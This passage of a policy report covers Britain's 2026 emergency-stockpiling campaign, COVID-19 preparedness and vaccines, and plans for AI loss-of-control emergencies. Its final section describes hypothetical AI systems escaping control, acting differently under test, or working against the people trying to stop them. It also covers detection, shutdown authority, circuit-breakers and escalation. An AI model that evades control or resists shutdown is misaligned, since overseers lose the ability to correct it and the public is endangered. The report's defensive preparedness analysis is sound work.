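Prices and ordinary growth explain very little of this rise in sales. Grocery prices were 2.6% higher than a year earlier, and total grocery sales in the four weeks to 1 November were up only 2.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Bottled Water Sales Rose 67% After 'Be Ready' Campaign Launch* (2026). The electronics chain Maplin also sold its entire stock of wind-up radios after the campaign launched, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Not everyone can afford three days of food*.

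The percentages make the response look larger than it was. Shoppers spent about £31 million more on the three kinds of goods than a year before. The think tank Verdant priced three days of food and water at about £12 per adult for the bare minimum and nearly £20 at typical prices, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*. At those prices, the extra £31 million would buy complete supplies for 1.5 to 2.6 million people, or about 3% to 5% of British adults. The number who completed a kit could be higher, because many people already had part of what they needed at home, or lower, if most shoppers bought only one or two items.

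Water is easier to check because the checklist gives an amount. If shoppers paid 25p a litre, which is cheap, the additional £9.2 million bought about 37 million litres. That is nine litres each for about 4 million people, or roughly 6% of the population. (Anyone who filled clean bottles from the tap would not appear in the sales data.)

Carey (2026), in *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK’s stockpile warning*, reported that goods were selling out five days after the campaign's launch, and EconoTimes' *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (2026) mentions separate data showing more gaps on the shelves for water and milk. Worldpanel's Fraser McKevitt denied that this was panic buying, and Clarke reports his evidence in *Grocery inflation edges up as sales of essentials jump*. The number of people buying tinned meat rose by 43%, or 400,000 a day, but the typical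 purchase stayed at about 500 grams. Fewer than a third of households bought any bottled water in October.

McKevitt is probably right that few people filled their trolleys, but the shops could still have run short. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found a similar pattern in the early pandemic, as LondonLovesBusiness' *What if the taps ran dry?* points out. Supermarket spending in the week of 16 March 2020 was 49% higher than a year earlier, mainly because many households each bought a little more than usual, and shelves emptied. The shops coped better in 2026 because demand rose sharply for a short list of goods, while total grocery spending barely changed.

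Cash is also on the list, and withdrawals leave a record. Ross and Wootton-Cane report in *Londoners worst prepared for emergency as Britons urged to stockpile* that the average withdrawal from cash machines reached £106.20 on one Friday after the launch, the highest ever. We can't tell from an average how many people took out emergency cash, and the cash-machine network Link said the increase was only slightly more than it would expect.

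### What people say they have

Surveys can cover what sales figures miss, such as supplies that people already had, but respondents may overstate what they have. The best example is the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), which questioned 10,791 adults between February and May, before the campaign. From a list of supplies, 37% said they had bottled drinking water for three days, which the list defined as at least nine litres per person. Respondents also reported how many litres they had. When officials divided these amounts by household size, only 4% had enough for three days, and 82% did not have enough for one.

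Answers about food vary almost as widely with the wording of the question. The table compares the official survey with three others: a YouGov survey for Link in March, a Barclays survey after the launch, and YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile*, from November. The Independent's *Households stash cash, torches and tinned goods in case of ‘emergency’* (2026) describes the Link survey, and Newswav gives its sample as more than 2,100 people.

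| What people said they had | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Non-perishable food for three days or more | 85% | Cabinet Office, before the launch |
| Food for three days that needs no cooking | 60% | Cabinet Office, before the launch |
| Tinned goods for an emergency | 47% | YouGov for Link, before the launch |
| Enough food and drinking water for three days | 44% | Barclays, after the launch |
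| An emergency stockpile | 30% | YouGov, after the launch |

The 60% and YouGov's 30% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the campaign halved the nation's supplies. A person with a full larder may not think of it as a stockpile, and someone with three days of rice may have no way to cook it in a power cut. The Barclays figure of 44% for food and water together also looks far too high, because only 4% had enough bottled water in the spring and the extra sales could have supplied only a few per cent more.

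The November poll also found that almost a quarter of adults had bought items for a stockpile in the past month. The Journal's *Do you have a stockpile in case of emergencies?* reports that buying was more common among older people, which fits the Leeds finding that older adults tend to have more supplies. In October 2022, when Britons were worried about winter power cuts, 11% of the 4,429 adults in YouGov's *Have you bought anything in recent weeks, specifically in case of blackouts* (2022) said they had recently bought something in case of blackouts. The later November figure is about twice as high, though the questions don't match exactly.

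A quarter of British adults is about 13 million people. If they accounted for all of the £31 million, they spent less than £2.50 each on average in the first ten days. The poll covers a longer period, so the figures are compatible, but they suggest that many of these people bought very little or counted tins they would have bought anyway. The polls and sales are fairly consistent evidence that people noticed the campaign and did something, but neither shows how many households can now get through three days. The government could find out by repeating its question about litres.

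### Who could not afford it

In the official survey, 29% said that a lack of money might stop them from preparing further, 25% didn't want to throw away expired products, 23% didn't know enough about what to do, 19% found emergencies too stressful to think about, and 18% had no space. A checklist mainly helps people who don't know what to do. It can also reduce waste by recommending food that people normally eat, but it doesn't solve a lack of money or space.

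Sözcü's *Hanelere yapılan 72 saatlik acil çağrı engele takıldı*, a Turkish news report, presented the survey behind the 29% figure as a response to the campaign, although the interviews ended five months before the launch. An open letter from more than 180 experts, farmers and food campaigners claimed that 29% of Britons can't afford a three-day reserve. The official question was about what might prevent further preparation, so the answers support a weaker claim.

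In a separate YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents after the launch, 29% expected to find it difficult to afford the recommended food and water, rising to 45% in households with incomes under £25,000. Parents for Future, a climate campaign group, paid for the poll, according to LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds*. The government replied that people can build up supplies slowly and that many of the steps are free.

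Verdant used income and savings, rather than opinion, to estimate that 3.1 million households, containing 6.4 million people, can't afford even a basic reserve. That is roughly one household in nine, far fewer than 29%, and probably closer to the share that really can't afford £12. One proposal is to give these households a single payment, at a total cost of about £70 million. This looks like good value if ministers want the campaign to work, because poorer households are likely to need help sooner in an emergency. The University of Leeds researchers found that people in poor health are also less likely to have most types of supplies, and for some of them the difficulty may be carrying heavy bottles home.

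### The campaign and the news around it

Sales jumped on the day of the launch, which is good evidence that the launch caused much of the increase. The effect of the government's advice is harder to separate from the effect of everything else people were hearing. The Cabinet Office wrote about storms and wildfires, but newspapers wrote about war, and the defence secretary had already warned that the country should be ready for one within 1,000 days. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of adults who thought war was likely to affect their area within two years rose from 19% to 28%. Someone who bought water in October may have wanted to follow the checklist, to prepare for war, or to get some before it sold out.

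Most of the free publicity also came in those first days, while the Cabinet Office planned to spread its advertising over the following weeks and months. Ten days of sales therefore can't show whether the advertisements work or whether people will replace expired supplies.

The official survey gives slight reason to doubt that wider attention to advice leads to more action. The share of adults who remembered seeing advice in the previous year rose from 19% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, but the share of those people who said they had acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. The share of all adults who said they had acted on advice therefore rose only from about 12% to 13%.

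The government could learn much more by running part of the campaign as an experiment. It could send a leaflet to a random half of the country's postcodes, wait a few months before sending it to the rest, and compare sales between the two halves in the meantime. News of a war would reach both halves equally, so any lasting difference would be due to the leaflet. The government could also test Wood and colleagues' advice by describing the threats in some leaflets and only the actions in others.

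### Sweden's week and Bongino's podcast

Sweden asks more of its households than Britain does. In late 2024 the Swedish civil contingencies agency began sending a new edition of the brochure *In Case of Crisis or War* to some five million households. The agency asks people to be able to manage for at least a week. The brochure discusses war openly, describing warning signals and shelters and reminding readers that everyone aged 16 to 70 living in Sweden can have a duty to help defend the country. The British checklist covers how to get through a power cut, but not what the state may ask of people in a war.

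Preparing for a longer period is harder. At three litres a day each, a family of four needs 36 litres of drinking water for three days and 84 litres (84 kilograms) for seven. On Verdant's prices, seven days of food and water would cost roughly £28 to £47 per adult. Sweden's request would protect people better if they followed it, but more people might give up. A proper comparison of the two countries would require asking the same questions about litres and days in both, because Swedes may overestimate their supplies as much as Britons do.

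In the same month, on 26 October, Dan Bongino, a former deputy director of the FBI, urged his podcast listeners to store at least three days of food, water and power supplies. His appeal was not part of a government campaign. RadarOnline's *Ex-FBI Deputy Director Issues Chilling Warning to Americans to Stockpile Food* (2026) reports that he also recommended emergency radios, batteries, water filters and equipment for collecting rainwater. He pointed to the American military's preparations for losing civilian power and water but did not predict a particular disaster.

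Like the British campaign, Bongino told people what to do without naming the threat. The main difference was that he told them to get their supplies "today", whereas British ministers wanted households to build them up gradually. If millions of people followed his advice at once, they could cause the shortage he was warning about. Listeners might also suppose that a former FBI official knew of a danger he wasn't revealing. There is no public sales data or polling on how many people followed his advice, so its effect is unknown.

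### Beyond the third day

Three days of supplies is a useful target when someone will restore the power or deliver water on the fourth day, but in a global catastrophe nobody may be able to. A complete kit would still help a family with somewhere to shelter stay indoors during the first days of nuclear fallout. After that, their survival would depend on farms, fuel, public order and stocks far larger than a cupboard can hold.

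Willingness to buy tins is also poor evidence of how people would behave when preparation is harder. It is easier to support a general call by spending £12 on food that one can eat later than to accept rationing, share a house with strangers or plant potatoes instead of rice. The British shoppers also bought from a working supply chain. Factories and warehouses replaced what they took, so the country's total stock of food could grow. Once deliveries have stopped, each tin a household buys leaves less food for others.

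The experts, farmers and campaigners who signed the open letter in October also warned the prime minister that no one was responsible for feeding people if food supplies failed, according to IBTimes UK, and asked for national, regional and local food stores. In the poll for Parents for Future, 79% of parents wanted the government to publish a plan for keeping food available in an emergency.

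## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test of earlier preparation

COVID-19 tested governments' preparations far more severely than any exercise could. An estimated 22 million more people died worldwide than in normal years. Because almost every country faced the same virus within a few months, researchers can compare countries that had prepared in very different ways, although they have disagreed about what the comparison shows.

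### A country that had planned for influenza

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The government announced a public inquiry in May 2021, during the pandemic, and later appointed a former judge, Heather Hallett, to chair it. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

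British officials had based their planning on two scenarios for infectious disease. These were the figures in the 2019 risk assessment:

| Scenario | People ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 32.8 million | 820,000 |
| Any other new infectious disease | 2,000 | 200 |

Officials based the second scenario on the 2002-2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They had no scenario in which a new virus other than influenza infected millions of people. COVID-19 was caused by such a virus, and over 225,000 people in Britain had died with the disease by June 2023.

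Britain had contact tracers and specialist hospital units for small outbreaks, with eight beds in England for dangerous airborne diseases. Its 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that nobody could contain a new influenza virus and that the health service would have to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Nobody had worked out how to trace and isolate contacts on the scale of a pandemic. The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the government couldn't produce it, and Hallett doubted that it had ever existed.

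Officials had expected to adapt the influenza strategy to other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Ministers abandoned the strategy in early 2020 and imposed a lockdown that nobody had planned. The Treasury had never studied what would happen if the whole population stayed at home for months. The planners' influenza scenario was several times deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be in Britain, but they had planned to manage the deaths and given little thought to preventing them.

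Britain could also have learned from South Korea, which quarantined about 17,000 people during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Players in Exercise Alice asked for a briefing on how South Korea did this, and for a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the 12 actions that came out of the exercise, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison. South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories, and expanded testing quickly in January 2020. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Both also had advantages that Britain lacked, including a public that remembered a recent outbreak, so laboratories can't explain all of the difference.

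British officials had a partial defence. The head of the civil contingencies secretariat told the inquiry that her staff couldn't have planned for many pandemic scenarios at once. Two expert witnesses thought it unreasonable to expect full readiness for an outbreak of an unknown pathogen on this scale, and Hallett agreed. But one of the witnesses called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested preparing general capabilities instead of a response to every possible disease. A laboratory that can run a new test on thousands of samples a day would be useful in many kinds of outbreak, so officials could build one without choosing among scenarios.

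### What Britain had changed by 2026

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said the most important of her ten recommendations was for an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Markson's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (2025) reported that the government broadly agreed with Hallett's proposals but avoided several, including this one. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the first recommendation, on simplifying the system, as closed.

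The table shows what happened to five of the ten:

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee for preparedness, and fewer bodies overall | Closed by the Cabinet Office in 2025 |
| Several scenarios for each risk | More general pandemic scenarios since 2022, though Hallett considered the work unfinished in 2024 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 |
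| A report within three months of each exercise | Full Pegasus findings due in winter 2026, over a year after its third day |
| An independent statutory body | Not adopted in the government's response of January 2025 |

Progress on the rest is hard to follow. The UK government's *Public inquiry recommendations and the government's response* is meant to track such promises, but in May 2026 Hallett's first ten recommendations were still listed as due to be added in the next update. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) claims "strong progress" in Scotland, but this is the government's own assessment. The easiest changes to confirm are new committees and documents. It would be more useful to know how many people Britain could test and trace in the first month of an outbreak, and officials would need a live drill to find out.

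### The countries that scored highest

Britain's reputation for preparedness in 2019 rested partly on the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published that October, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on their health systems, on keeping international commitments, and on wider risks such as political instability. The average was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

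Researchers had scored 195 countries from public information, such as whether a government had a plan or a law. This is a reasonable way to compare so many countries, but a government could earn points for a plan it would abandon within weeks. A high total could also hide a serious weakness, as it did for the United States, which ranked 175th for access to health care. Hallett wrote that if anyone had asked what Britain was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy.

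Early in the pandemic, several teams compared countries' preparedness scores with their reported deaths per head. Some found no link, and others found that countries with higher scores had suffered more deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the relationship changed over time in major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. One plausible explanation is that the virus reached well-connected, high-scoring countries first, and that their preparations (or their wealth) helped more once vaccines arrived.

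### Why the answer depends on how deaths are counted

A country that tests widely reports more of its COVID-19 deaths, so good preparation can make its record look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) cites estimates that countries detected only 7% of infections worldwide and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number.

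Researchers can avoid relying on tests by estimating excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal years. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) compared excess deaths with official deaths in the first wave. The Index's score for detecting disease was the one most consistently linked to the deaths missing from official counts.

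Age matters as well, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have more of them. These invented figures show how much the two corrections can change:

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths per million people | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of deaths reported | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths per million | 900 | 300 |
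| Deaths per million expected from its age structure | 1,250 | 500 |
| True deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 3 |

The well-prepared country's reported death rate was three times the other country's. Its true death rate was lower, however, and after adjusting for age, the other country's true death rate was nearly four times as high.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made both corrections in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure, and adjusted for national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores on the Index had lower death rates.

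This is better evidence than the early studies provided, but it isn't conclusive. Many poor countries don't register every death, so researchers had to model the excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues did not find the link when they used estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the team had also worked on the Index. Even a reliable link wouldn't prove that preparedness saved the lives, because countries with laboratories and emergency plans often have stable governments that people trust. The most reasonable conclusion is that the early results don't show that preparation is useless, and that governments can't use the Index to work out how many lives a particular measure would save.

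### Disease X

The development of COVID-19 vaccines is a stronger argument for preparing for a threat that nobody can name. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X", its name for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic, to its list of diseases that urgently needed research. WHO wanted research, such as work on vaccine platforms, that would help against a new disease as well as the known ones. A platform is a way of delivering a vaccine that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component, while most of the manufacturing stays the same.

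In 2020 developers had a vaccine within a year. The fastest before that, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Earlier research helped at almost every step:

1. After SARS, scientists learned that antibodies against the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, can block infection. Vaccine developers therefore knew which part of the new virus to target.
2. The spike changes shape when it enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape are less useful. By 2017, researchers working on MERS had found that two small alterations hold the spike in its earlier shape.
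3. Other scientists had spent years on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. They had learned to stop it causing too much inflammation and to protect it inside tiny particles of fat. The company Moderna had already tested mRNA vaccines against other viruses in people.
4. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a design, which used the alterations from the MERS work.
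5. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after the genome appeared.
6. Companies overlapped the stages of testing, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Britain authorised the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome.

The University of Oxford developed its COVID-19 vaccine differently, by adapting a MERS vaccine that its scientists had already tested in people. The MERS vaccine used a harmless virus to carry a MERS gene, which the scientists replaced with one from the new virus.

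Earlier research made the greatest difference before the first injection. The other 261 days were spent mainly on trials, manufacturing and regulatory review. These steps were quick partly because of public money, and partly because so many people were catching the disease that trials soon produced results.

### A virus from a familiar family

Covid vaccines may be a poor test of preparing for the unknown, because SARS and MERS were already on WHO's list of priority diseases by name. Scientists had been studying coronaviruses for years, so their success in developing vaccines quickly in 2020 could only show that it helps to prepare for a known danger. A vaccine against a virus from a neglected family might have taken much longer.

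Supporters of the Disease X approach reply that scientists can prepare for an unknown virus by studying the family it belongs to. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about half of which could spread to humans. Nobody can make a vaccine against each one, but the viruses known to infect people belong to only about two dozen families. Scientists can choose one or two viruses from each family as prototypes, find the best target for a vaccine, and take a vaccine through early human trials. When a related virus appears, they can adapt that work. Barney Graham, who helped design Moderna's vaccine, had argued for this approach before the pandemic, and in 2024 WHO reorganised its priorities around families.

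This reply is convincing, but it narrows the claim. Prototype research prepares people for an unknown virus that resembles a known one, and it may fail even then. HIV has killed some 40 million people, and scientists have studied it since the 1980s, but they still have no vaccine because the virus changes quickly and hides inside people's cells.

The label "Disease X" deserves little credit for the vaccines of 2020. Most of the essential research was on named viruses or began before 2018. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund for vaccine development, made three grants for vaccine platforms against Disease X in late 2018 and early 2019, but none led to an authorised COVID-19 vaccine. The University of Queensland stopped work on its vaccine because it made some HIV tests falsely positive, Imperial College London did not take its vaccine into late-stage trials, and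 the German company CureVac withdrew its first vaccine after a disappointing trial. Three grants are too few to judge a strategy by, and CEPI supported more successful vaccines once the pandemic began.

The term "Disease X" is useful because it gives funders a reason to pay for research that no existing outbreak would justify. Someone still has to choose the virus families, assign the laboratories and pay for the trials before the term can lead to any results. British officials used a similarly broad phrase, "ready for flu, ready for anything", to describe a plan for influenza, but they never built the tracing system that another virus would require.

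### From 326 days to 100

In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that if COVID-19 vaccines had been available that soon, they could have prevented about eight million more deaths by the end of 2021.

Faster vaccine design alone can't meet the target. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine took 105 days from its start to the first announced result, so the vaccine would have missed the target even if designing it had taken no time. Regulators would need to authorise emergency use on less evidence about the new vaccine and rely more on trials of its prototype. That could be sensible for a virus that kills one person in ten, but it would be harder to justify for a mild one. Factories would also have to be ready to switch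 production, and someone would have to pay to keep them ready.

Researchers in Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, four days after the government declared an outbreak in January 2025. They could start that quickly because the virus was known and vaccine doses were already in storage. No one has yet met the 100-day target with a vaccine for a new pandemic virus.

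### Who shares the virus and who gets the vaccine

Developers can't start work until someone shares the pathogen or its genetic sequence. Countries may hesitate to share these because reporting an outbreak can damage trade and tourism. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, was meant to offer countries something in return for sharing. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

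The details are in an annex that negotiators haven't finished. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement without it. In November 2026, member states were aiming to complete the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, isn't part of the agreement.

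Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that they would then share data without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an alternative from African countries, in which pathogens and data would stay under national or regional control and manufacturers would have to accept terms of access and sign a contract with WHO before using them.

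Open publication of the virus's genetic sequence let scientists start designing vaccines within two days in 2020, so a system that delayed access to such data could lead to deaths. But a government may also delay sharing it if it expects nothing in return. Manufacturers could avoid much of this conflict by signing contracts before an outbreak, so that nobody has to negotiate while the virus is spreading.

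Negotiators also disagree about which threats the annex should cover. A draft quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defines a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. A note in the draft leaves open whether to list examples and whether to exclude influenza viruses. A broad definition is more likely to include the next pandemic virus, but laboratories need to know which of their samples it covers.

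### American stocks and vaccine funding

The United States had a national stockpile in 2020, but it held too little. Officials had distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, which filter out most airborne particles, during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1% of what the health department thought the country might need in a year of a severe pandemic.

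President Trump took a broader approach to stockpiling in August 2025, when he ordered officials to fill a reserve with a six-month supply of ingredients for about 26 critical medicines. These would be useful in a pandemic, a war or a trade dispute, but would do little against a new virus that existing medicines can't treat.

In the same month, the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines don't protect well against infections of the nose and throat, and promised to support other vaccine technologies. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months as the virus changed, but protection against severe illness and death, which matters most in a pandemic, was much stronger. Many older methods require manufacturers to grow a virus or produce a protein in living cells,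 which usually takes longer than making mRNA.

Cancelling work on a platform can weaken preparation for undiscovered viruses as well as for the disease named in the contract. In May 2025, the department had also cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for vaccines against influenza strains that might cause a pandemic. In December, CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of one of these vaccines.

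## Plans for an AI emergency: detection, authority, shutdown and recovery

In most rich countries, a doctor who suspects Ebola must report it, a public laboratory confirms the diagnosis, and health officials can legally isolate the patient. It is much less clear who would report, confirm or contain an AI system that began to act outside anyone's control. RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophes left out response and recovery for AI. Researchers have since proposed several plans, and governments have adopted parts of them.

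A usable plan has to specify who watches for trouble, who confirms it, who has the authority to order a shutdown, and which systems to switch off. It also has to cover how people get food and water during the shutdown, and when it is safe to reconnect the systems.

### Who would notice

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the US government's readiness against three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign state steals a powerful system, and someone uses a publicly released system to develop a biological weapon.

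The loss-of-control story begins at a company whose newest system speeds up its AI research about tenfold. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. Some worried employees want to alert the government but don't know whom to contact.

Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading AI developers. They also recommended a hotline staffed by people who could understand what callers reported, and government inspectors inside the companies, as in American nuclear power stations. The interviews would be cheap and would need no new technology, but they depend on employees being willing to talk.

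The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2025 detection still depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. A system may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run and modify it with nobody monitoring them.

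Some American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, among others. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, generally allows 72 hours. Officials can learn from a report that arrives after 15 days, but that is far too late to help them stop the incident.

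The deadlines also don't start until the company knows something has happened. In one of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### Who would confirm it

If computers fail at several banks and hospitals on the same morning, the cause could be an AI system, criminals or a mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, with no attacker involved. If officials had treated it as an attack and shut down networks, they would have made the disruption worse.

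Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Part of the trouble is that people use "loss of control" for very different events. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
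- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They separated deviation from the more serious events with an economic threshold that American officials already use for national emergencies. The threshold makes false alarms less likely, but the full damage may become clear only after the best time to act. An official on duty needs earlier signs, such as several unrelated companies reporting that they can't stop their systems, and engineers who can check those reports within hours.

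### Who may order a halt

The company running an AI system can usually stop it faster than any government. But an engineer who notices a problem overnight needs to know whether she may stop the system herself or must first get an executive's approval.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined AI developers' published safety frameworks and related laws into a model of a typical company. The documents named someone who could expand a system's use, but nobody who could reduce it, nobody who could pause or restrict the system, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately, but outsiders can't check.

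If a company refuses to stop, the government needs the power to stop it. Wasil and colleagues proposed that within 48 hours of detecting a dangerous acceleration in AI research, the federal government should halt work on the system, secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and bring together AI and national security experts. No federal law appears to be written for ordering such a halt. A provision of the Communications Act lets the president close telephone and data networks during a war or the threat of one, but this would cut off far more than one company.

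Wasil and colleagues speculated that over the following weeks and years, the government would take over the most dangerous AI development and seek an agreement with China. They saw few good options once model weights had been stolen, because nobody can recall every copy, so they advised putting most of the effort into preventing the theft.

### A proposal for what to switch off

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) contains the most detailed plan for shutting systems down. The plan is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

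He starts by asking whether people could regain control, even with extreme losses, or not at all. If they could, they would need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering. If they couldn't, no response plan would help, and the only useful work would be making control recoverable beforehand.

He divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many automated systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, much as trading programs can crash a stock market in minutes. Disconnecting the systems from one another stops the problem. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so it may adapt to whatever they do.

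For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and quick to reset. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Nuclear reactors also shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. If an AI circuit-breaker fails, the AI systems should disconnect by default.

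Against an adversarial system he recommends escalation, in which officials approve increasingly drastic steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. More senior people would have to approve the costlier steps. The table shows both approaches at his three levels of severity:

| Class | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disruption limited to about one data centre | Automatic off switches, and points where a person must approve the next action | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
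| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | National emergency shutdowns of AI, dividing networks, limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, action with other countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse |

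Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are mostly unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. If a thousand data centres each had a circuit-breaker with a one-in-10,000 chance of tripping by mistake on any day, there would be a false alarm about every ten days. That rate would be tolerable if each false alarm only lost a company some work at one data centre, but not if it cut off a country's electricity.

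He suggests taking a measure only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure would. Officials would also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down a country's networks for a day costs $20 billion and would avert $200 billion of damage if the threat is real. The shutdown is then worth ordering if the chance of a real threat is above 10%. If backup systems and local stocks halved the cost of the shutdown, that threshold would fall to 5%.

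A shutdown causes less disruption if it is limited to the systems that need to stop. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations unable to tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend much more than they need to. Stix and colleagues recommend checking from the start where each system will run, what it could affect and what it has permission to do, and limiting it accordingly. For example, an AI system that writes a power company's maintenance schedule doesn't need permission to operate the grid. If it never gets that permission, the company can turn it off and write the schedule by hand.

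Gruetzemacher acknowledges large gaps in his framework. It leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, draws vague boundaries between its classes, and includes little on coordination between countries. The first gap is the most serious, because officials have to know whether an event is accidental or adversarial before they can choose a response. RAND's exercises on AI cyberattacks suggest that they may not know for some time. The most practical part of the framework is the circuit-breakers for a single data centre, because one company can install and test them.

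### Living through a shutdown and recovering from it

Cutting power to stop an AI system would also stop water pumps, fuel stations and, once their generators ran out, many hospitals. Gruetzemacher estimates that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. His priorities for limiting this harm are food supplies, medicines and backup power, so a country with grain reserves is already partly prepared.

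American planning for an AI emergency is limited. A January 2021 law required a plan for keeping the economy going after a very large cyberattack or other disaster. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) concluded that the country didn't need a separate plan because existing ones were sufficient.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is encouraging evidence about recovery. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning. But Spain's grid operator could draw power from France and Morocco, which might not be available if several countries shut down together. The blackout also left the equipment largely intact, and there was no opponent to interfere with the restart.

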